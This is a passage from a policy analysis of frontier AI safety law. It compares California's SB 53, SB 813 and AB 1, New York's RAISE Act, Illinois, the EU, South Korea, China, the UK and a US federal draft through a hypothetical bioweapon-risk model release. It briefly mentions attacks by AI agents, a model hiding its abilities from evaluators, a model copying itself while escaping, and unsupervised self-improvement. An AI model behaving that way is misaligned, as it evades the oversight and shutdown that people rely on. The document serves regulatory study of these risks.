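The last row matters most for vagueness because it covers how much risk a company will accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining this, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Copying competitors would improve these parts of the frameworks less than any other. If a law relies on frameworks, the limit on acceptable risk therefore still depends on the same undefined words that critics disliked in SB 1047.

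A low score does not show that a company is careless, because Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The benchmark came from a framework that one of the team had earlier proposed with others, so a company could dispute its criteria and weights. Some companies have also revised their documents, including Anthropic in February 2026.

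Stelling and colleagues accept that their scoring also required subjective judgment. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can challenge any of them, but this does not measure how often two people scoring a framework separately reach the same result. A high rate of agreement would suggest that auditors and courts could read the frameworks' promises consistently. The team considers it legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53.

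They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors. If every company promises only to add no more danger than its rivals already have, all of them can become less safe without breaking a promise.

Legislators can make a standard more definite without choosing the thresholds themselves. They could require every framework to state a measurable trigger, the action that follows, and the person who can stop a release. The EU's Code of Practice already includes something similar. A company could still choose a trigger that its models will never reach, but critics could then challenge a particular number. California can also influence how detailed frameworks are while it implements SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists this among the choices the state has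 to make at the start.

### Outside verifiers

An independent verification organization is a state-certified private body that reviews AI models and systems for safety risks. California created the category with SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in a California State Senate press release. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. A verifier must have enough technical expertise and be free of control by the company it reviews. It can accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on its findings.

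The law gave the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set the application requirements and the criteria for choosing verifiers. After the attacks by AI agents, Newsom moved that deadline up to May 1, 2027, in Executive Order N-9-26. He also set a deadline of December 1, 2027, for what appears to be the registry of AI auditors under AB 1405, the companion law he signed that month.

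SB 813 is fairly clear about who can be a verifier but doesn't specify what standard a verifier should apply. Each applicant has to submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency can reject a poor proposal, and it must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. But two approved verifiers could still use different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against rules that someone else wrote.

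An earlier draft would have brought the system closer to financial auditing. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a state commission would have published a minimum standard for compliance with the law and an advanced standard for safety beyond that, and reviewed both every year. Even the advanced standard would have required only "a level of risk that is appropriate" for a system's purpose, its likely misuses and the people it affects. The commission would have had to define "appropriate", but all verifiers would then have used the same definition.

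When verifiers use different standards, a company can look for a lenient verifier. Suppose three verifiers each independently have a 30 percent chance of approving a borderline model. The chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A ban on paying verifiers for favourable results does not prevent this, because the company can still hire the verifier whose methods suit it. Banks did much the same before the 2008 financial crisis, when they could choose which credit rating agencies would grade their mortgage securities.

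AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to large developers. Pollution control offers good evidence for this approach. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Some plants chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

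The Gujarat result supports having the state assign auditors, but it only partly applies to AI. Gujarat's pollution limits were numbers, so a second inspector could take another reading and catch an auditor who had lied. If a verifier of AI models wrongly calls a risk "appropriate", a second verifier may disagree without being able to show that the first was dishonest or even mistaken. State assignment protects verifiers' independence, but someone still has to define the standard they apply.

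Newsom's order asked for advice on the idea of checking developers' frameworks and risk assessments under standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". In November the Government Operations Agency recommended instead that the state set baseline standards, which would address the vagueness if the standards cover test results as well as procedures.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal relies more on public disclosure. According to the Assembly committee, an independent evaluator would see a developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models, and publish a review stating whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer's estimate of each main risk. A series of these reviews could show developers and courts what experts find convincing. The reviews would be much less useful if evaluators avoided strong criticism to stay on good terms with developers.

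The federal government has begun a voluntary version. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before the January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum standards for their internal controls, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

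Standards for internal controls are easier to write than standards for risk. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests, that a safety team saw the results and that a senior officer approved the release. A company can do all of this and still release a dangerous model. The controls make it harder for a company to ignore a bad result, but they do not specify which results count as bad.

### Safe harbours

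A safe harbour is a provision that protects a company from some or all liability if it takes a specified step. It appeals to developers because they can take the step before release and know it will protect them later. The first version of SB 813 contained one. Private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The injured person could have rebutted the presumption with evidence of carelessness.

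The presumption would have protected developers less than it seems to, because the injured person in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness. It would have made a large difference only if courts demanded unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if jurors gave the certificate great weight. A certified developer would still have faced a trial over whether its tests were good enough.

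Some safe harbours are much stronger. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a medical device that federal regulators approved after a full review. The manufacturer gets certainty, but injured patients may get nothing even if the regulators made a mistake. This trade-off is easier to defend when a public agency, rather than a private body chosen by the manufacturer, has examined the product in depth.

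A safe harbour also needs its own standard. The original SB 813 required a certifying body to have a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", so the certifier, rather than a jury, would have decided what was acceptable. Ohio's cybersecurity law has a similar problem. Since 2018 it has given businesses a defence to certain data-breach lawsuits if their security program "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. It helps that companies know which frameworks count, but a court may still have to decide what "reasonably conforms" means.

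An AI model's certification can also become outdated. Suppose a certifier approves a model in March, and in June someone publishes a simple way around its safeguards. If the certificate still protects the developer, the developer has little reason to fix the weakness quickly. The original SB 813 partly addressed this by letting certifiers withdraw certificates and by protecting only models that were certified when the injury occurred. But a developer that can suddenly lose its protection has less of the certainty that a safe harbour is supposed to provide.

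Legislators eventually dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. A careful developer can therefore show the audit to a jury, and an injured person can argue that it was superficial. The law also says that failing to follow a standard does not by itself make anyone liable. This is fair to both sides but does little to help a developer predict who will win.

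### Orders before release or in an emergency

A regulator that rules on a developer's specific case can give it more certainty than a safe harbour would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this approach in June 2026. The Assembly committee quotes him as saying that frontier models should undergo testing and auditing as aircraft do, and that officials should block or reverse the release of those that "do not meet high standards of safety". This approach depends on written standards, and although aviation regulators have detailed rules for wings and engines, nobody has equivalent rules for a model's tendency to deceive its developer.

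Aviation also shows that regulators who have a numerical estimate of risk must still decide how much risk to tolerate, and for how long. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated internally that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the agency grounded the fleet three days later.

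Emergency powers are narrower than a duty to win approval. Newsweek reports that under AB 1, the California Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, or to disclose information about a critical safety incident. Such an order is about as definite as law can be, because it names the company, the model and the action.

The uncertainty arises before an order is issued, when a company is trying to work out what would trigger one. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the government could shut models down "if the risks are too high", which is no more precise than "unreasonable risk". A suspension could cost a large developer many millions of dollars a day, so a cautious company might avoid lawful projects that officials could dislike. Drafters could reduce this deterrent by requiring officials to give written reasons and by making each order expire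 within a fixed period, such as 14 days, unless a court extended it. Publishing the reasons would also show other developers what officials consider too dangerous.

Under the November recommendations, companies would need verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California. A shutdown protocol is one of the easier safety measures to define precisely. A law could require a company to stop every copy on its own servers within 30 minutes, and a verifier could time an unannounced drill. The drill would not test whether the company could stop copies on other people's computers, which a model might have made while escaping or customers might have downloaded lawfully.

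### California's proposals and the four questions

Any safety standard must specify which harm it covers, how likely that harm is allowed to be, how sure the developer must be, and who judges this and when. The table compares the main provisions of the November recommendations and AB 1 on these points. It is based on the outlines published by Newsom's and Bauer-Kahan's offices and the reports by Newsweek and Mowshowitz.

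| Provision | What it would settle | What it would leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| November: state baseline standards | Who sets the standard: the state, not each company | Officials would decide which harms to cover, how much risk to allow and what evidence to require |
| November: independent testing | When outsiders test: during training, development and deployment | Testers would judge how sure they need to be, unless the state's standards specify it |
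| November: emergency shutdown | Who can stop a model | Officials would decide how likely a disaster must be, and how strong the evidence |
| November: cap on recursive self-improvement | Which danger: AI that designs its successor without human input | Officials would decide how much automation to allow and when to impose the cap |
| AB 1: risk assessment | Which harm: catastrophic risk, including recursive self-improvement. Who judges first: the developer, before internal use and before release | Developers and evaluators would judge how likely the harm is and how sure to be |
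| AB 1: embedded evaluators | Who checks large developers: evaluators assigned by the state | Evaluators would judge whether the developer's evidence is convincing |
| AB 1: emergency orders | Who can act: the Office of Emergency Services | Officials would decide how serious and how certain the danger must be |

The proposals are most definite about who judges a model's risk. This improves on SB 53, under which a developer can assess its own model, find the risk low and hear from the state only after something goes wrong. Assessment before internal use is especially valuable, since one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was still unreleased.

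Bauer-Kahan's office and the governor's outline are much less definite about how likely a disaster is allowed to be and how sure anyone must be that it will not happen. Suppose a developer assesses a new model and puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 5,000. The state's evaluator examines the same tests, thinks the model may have hidden some of its abilities, and puts the chance at 1 in 500. Both followed the required procedure. Neither the office nor the outline gives a figure that would show whether the company may proceed, and waiting for an emergency order would turn an ordinary disagreement between experts into a crisis.

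Legislators may be right not to set a numerical risk limit yet, because risk estimates are so unreliable, but they could still decide what happens when experts disagree. A clause might read, "If the evaluator cannot confirm the developer's assessment, the developer shall not release the model until it has answered the evaluator's objections in writing and the Office of Emergency Services has ruled on them within 30 days." The office would still have to judge how much risk is too much, but the developer would know before release who makes the final decision, how long it will take and which objections it has to answer. Each ruling would also give later developers some guidance.

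Requiring the office's approval before a developer may proceed would delay some harmless models by a month. A legislature that finds this delay unacceptable could reverse the default, so that the developer may proceed unless the office objects within 30 days. Both versions use the same vague words about risk, but if the office were too short of staff to reply in time, the first would block a doubtful model and the second would allow it.

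## The same model in different jurisdictions

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue plans to release a new model worldwide in February 2027. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold in every law that has one. In its tests, 30 of 100 novices who used the model without safeguards wrote a workable plan for spreading a dangerous virus, compared with 20 of another 100 who had only the internet. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two groups were equally able. The finished product has safeguards, which blocked 97 percent of 2,000 attempts to get the same help. Five of the company's specialists estimate about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year that someone will use the model to kill more than 50 people, while four others estimate about 1 in 500.

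### California

In California the company may release the model unless its own safety framework forbids it. If the company promised in the framework that its safeguards would block 99 percent of attempts, releasing the model breaks that promise and the attorney general can sue. If it promised only "adequate" safeguards, the state has to persuade a court that 97 percent is inadequate.

SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), lists four violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement about risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the company's own framework. The penalty for each is up to $1 million. This company earns that amount in about 26 minutes.

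Three of the four violations concern what the company writes, so the disagreement among its specialists matters mainly for how the company describes it. By the day of release, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but it need not publish each specialist's estimate. If it wrote that its specialists considered the risk "very low" and left out the four who did not, the state could call the summary materially misleading. The company would reply that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A court would then still have to apply a reasonableness test, but to the company's statement rather than to the model.

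### New York from January 2027

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states require identical frameworks. The required topics are the same, but the wording differs slightly. According to CalMatters, a California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A page of general principles might therefore satisfy California but not New York, although the New York text does not specify how much detail is enough.

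New York does forbid large developers from deploying a frontier model there before filing a statement that lists their addresses, their main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar rule. Neither rule depends on how dangerous a model is, so a company that has filed may release the model that helps novices plan an attack.

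If someone gets past the safeguards and causes a critical safety incident, the company has 72 hours to report it, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours can start before the company reaches a conclusion, because the period also runs from when the company learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This stops a company from gaining time by investigating slowly, but it also means that lawyers can dispute when the 72 hours began.

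The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The separate office that will receive the company's reports made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

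Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". If she meant that the office could do this by regulation, a developer could fairly object that none of the act's provisions requires a company to be able to shut down a model. The act lets the office make rules to implement those provisions and add reporting or publication requirements. The developer could cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down a health council's smoking restrictions because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

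### Illinois and its auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of its wording from California's law and has the same maximum penalties as New York's, but it delays the duty to have a framework until January 2028. So in February 2027, the company would have to summarize for Illinois the assessments it made under a framework that only California and New York required.

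From 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework and disclosure duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor also describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

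Suppose the company releases a similar model in 2028. If the company promises in its framework to block 99 percent of attempts and its safeguards block 97 percent, the auditor should report the difference, although two auditors might disagree about whether the company has still substantially complied. If it promises to block only 90 percent, it has kept its promise, and the act does not require the auditor to judge whether 90 percent is safe enough.

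The act also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but little comparable exists for AI safety frameworks. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the company still chooses its auditor, as did the Gujarat factories whose auditors were more likely to report falsely. Publication partly makes up for this, because outsiders can see what the auditor examined.

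The four pessimistic specialists would have some protection if they objected. Illinois bars a developer from retaliating against safety staff who tell officials about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The specialists would need only reasonable cause for their belief, not proof that 1 in 500 was the right estimate. California protects such employees too, but New York's act does not, as the think tank CSIS noted in its comparison of state and international rules. No official in any of the three states has to approve the release.

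### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the company to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". If the company has signed the Code of Practice, it must also explain to the AI Office why it finds the remaining risk acceptable under its own criteria. A report that gave only the five optimistic specialists' view would be hard to defend, since their colleagues' estimates differ from theirs by a factor of 40.

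The company does not have to wait for the office to agree. If the Commission later overrules it, the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The EU rules on serious incidents show how guidance can make a vague duty more exact. The act requires providers to report these incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm, with 10 days for an incident involving a death.

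### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The developer of a sufficiently powerful system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. An implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, but the system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously and widely affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, officials said that no existing model met all these conditions. The company would find it hard to argue that its model could not have such serious and widespread effects, given results like those from its virus test.

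The company may release the model, because the act neither requires approval nor specifies how far a developer must reduce a risk. If the ministry finds that the company has violated the safety duties, it can order the company to correct or stop the violation. It can fine a company that disobeys up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. If a company fails to tell users that a product uses generative AI, the ministry can impose the same fine without a prior order. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposed fines, so the company might face none in February 2027.

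### China's pass rates

China comes closest to setting a numerical test for safety. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, in practice before launch. The provider could use the underlying model internally without doing either.

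A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, explains how to assess a model's answers. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a similar sample of legitimate questions, so a provider cannot pass with a model that refuses nearly everything. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and uses the same method.

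Chance affects the result, since a model that would refuse 94 percent of all prohibited questions still has a better than one in four chance of reaching 95 percent on a sample of 300. But once testers have marked the answers, anyone can tell whether the model passed without having to decide whether the provider was reasonable.

The 31 risks mostly concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of other people's rights. TC260-003 separately told providers to pay attention to the danger of a model helping to make biological or chemical weapons, but set no pass rate for it. The company would therefore learn from the test whether its model was safe by Chinese censors' standards, but very little about the question its specialists disagree about.

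A pass rate would also be a poor measure of that danger, because an attacker may need only one useful answer about a weapon. An occasional insulting answer, by contrast, does limited harm, however often users try to provoke one. The company's safeguards blocked 97 percent of attempts, which would exceed the 95 percent requirement. But if each attempt had an independent 3 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 23 times would have about an even chance of getting through.

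Chinese authorities can order a provider to suspend its service. Other laws set the fines, which can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law in the most serious cases.

### The United Kingdom

The British government announced in July 2024 that it intended to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but Parliament has not passed such a law. The AI Security Institute tests models only if developers agree, and it cannot stop a release. No AI safety statute would therefore require the company to submit a framework, a risk assessment or an incident report if it released its model in Britain.

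If the company were based in Britain, it might be covered by the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which imposes a duty to protect the public so far as is reasonably practicable. Fines under the Act have no upper limit, and the prosecution does not have to show that anyone came to harm. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over dangerous bacteria in a cooling system, although the prosecution had not proved that any member of the public had inhaled them.

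The wording of the 1974 act seems broad enough to cover a decision to release a dangerous model. But no court has applied it this way, and a judge might hesitate to treat a stranger's future crime as a risk from the company's business. If a court did, the company would bear the burden of proof, which is a heavier burden than it faces under any of the American laws.

### The federal draft and state law

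In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. As of December, nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with the three state laws. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and risk summaries, as they do in California, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The draft does not require an incident to have hurt anyone, whereas California legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

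The draft goes further than the states by having licensed verification organizations judge safety itself. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), these organizations would assess whether a developer's framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft's definition of that standard requires the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

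This test might make the specialists' disagreement irrelevant, because the model could pass even on the pessimists' estimate. Suppose the model brings $5 billion in benefits a year, and the feared attack would kill 1,000 people, whose lives officials value at $10 million each. The attack would then cause a $10 billion loss, and the pessimists' 1 in 500 annual chance makes the expected loss $20 million a year, so the model passes easily. If the attack would kill a million people, the expected annual loss is $20 billion on the pessimists' estimate and $500 million on the optimists'. The model then passes only on the optimists' estimate, so the verifier has to decide which group to believe.

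Developers would need a first assessment within a year of the law's enactment and then one every six months, so if the company released its model shortly after one assessment, the verifier might not assess it until months later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body in charge, could order an extra assessment after a significant change in risk.

The draft would set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and count each day separately. For a long violation, this would probably be stricter than the state laws. If the company ignored its framework for 90 days, it could owe $90 million under the draft, while a California court might well treat the whole episode as one violation worth $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft may instead be less strict, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

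The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the three state laws on frontier models, and that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal version. States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. Injured people could still sue for negligence, so the company would owe reasonable care whatever happened to the state statutes.

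The boundary between development and use is unclear. Under California's AB 1, an order to suspend a model's training would plainly concern development, while an order to withdraw a released model might remain valid. If the company retrains the model every month based on how customers use it, a rule about that retraining concerns both development and use.

Federal officials can already restrict a model without a safety statute. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Officials might try to use export controls again if they objected to the company's release. Because these controls serve national security and foreign policy, the company would have no published safety threshold to meet to avoid them.

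### The laws compared

The table shows the duties most relevant to this release. The Korean and Chinese entries paraphrase the original wording.

| Jurisdiction | Operative words | Likelihood and confidence required | Who judges | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | "Comply with" a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" risk | No limit on remaining risk; the developer chooses its thresholds and evidence | Developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | Summary by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
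| New York (from January 2027) | As in California, but "in detail" and how the developer "handles" risk | As in California | As in California; a state office receives reports | Summary by release; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | As in California; auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" | As in California | Developer and auditor, then a court if the attorney general sues | As in New York; audit every year | As in New York |
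| European Union | "Assess and mitigate" systemic risks; under the Code, keep them "acceptable" | The developer sets the criteria, with an "appropriate" safety margin | Developer, then the Commission, then the EU's courts | Report before release; first incident reports within 2 to 15 days | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| South Korea | Identify, assess and mitigate risks | No figure for either | Developer, then the ministry | Throughout the system's life | 30 million won for disobeying an order |
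| China | Pass a security assessment | 90 percent acceptable answers and 95 percent correct refusals, in random samples; no figure for weapons | Provider or a hired assessor, then the authorities | Before public launch | Suspension; fines under other laws, up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |
| United Kingdom | No statute on frontier models | None | Developer | No set time | None specific to AI |
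| United States (draft only) | "Acceptable levels" of risk mitigation | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; no level of confidence | Developer and licensed verifier; federal and state attorneys general enforce | Within a year of enactment, then every six months; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation per day |

No official in any of these places would have to choose between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 500 before the release. Only China among them requires officials to clear the service first, and their numerical tests mostly concern other dangers.

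### Are duties about documents clearer than duties about safety?

The table suggests that the clearest duties concern documents and reporting, while duties about safety itself are either open-ended or narrow enough to measure. The three state laws fit this pattern well because they specify in hours or days when a company must report an incident, but not how dangerous a released model may be. South Korea's open-ended duty to mitigate risks and China's narrow pass rates also fit.

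The hypothesis is easy to satisfy, however, because most safety duties are bound to be either open-ended or narrow. A duty both broad and measurable, such as a ban on any model with more than a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of killing 50 people, would count against it, but no law in the table contains one. The federal draft comes closest, since it compares all of a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk, but it provides no way to measure either.

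The first half of the hypothesis is only partly true. A company can easily tell whether it has filed its list of owners, but it is much harder to tell whether a summary is "materially misleading", or whether an incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", the phrase that left room for doubt about the Hugging Face attack. Both of these duties concern documents, yet they are about as vague as a duty of reasonable care. It is better to separate duties by whether someone can check compliance without estimating how dangerous the model is. An inspector can check a deadline, a contact list or a count of refused questions this way, but not the seriousness of an incident.

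A numerical promise in a framework, such as blocking 99 percent of attempts, moves a safety duty across that line, but the developer picks the number.

Politics explains part of the pattern, since only the modest state bills became law. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, including state bills, the EU's Code and voluntary industry commitments. All nine called for a safety framework published in some form, a risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. Companies find it easier to publish what they already do than to accept a limit on risk set by others.

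Lobbying probably doesn't fully explain the vague standards. China's government depends far less on its technology companies' consent, yet it has set exact pass rates only for the content it wants to control, and none for help with weapons. One country is weak evidence, especially since Chinese officials may care more about political content. But we would expect this pattern if regulators everywhere lacked a reliable way to measure the risk of a catastrophe.

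The clearest duties do not carry the largest penalties. The company risks a $600 million penalty in Europe in a dispute over whether a risk was "acceptable", but $1,000 a day in New York for failing to file a list of names. Vagueness therefore exposes it to larger fines in Europe than under the American laws now in force, where even a developer that badly misjudges what a court will find adequate can usually afford the fine.
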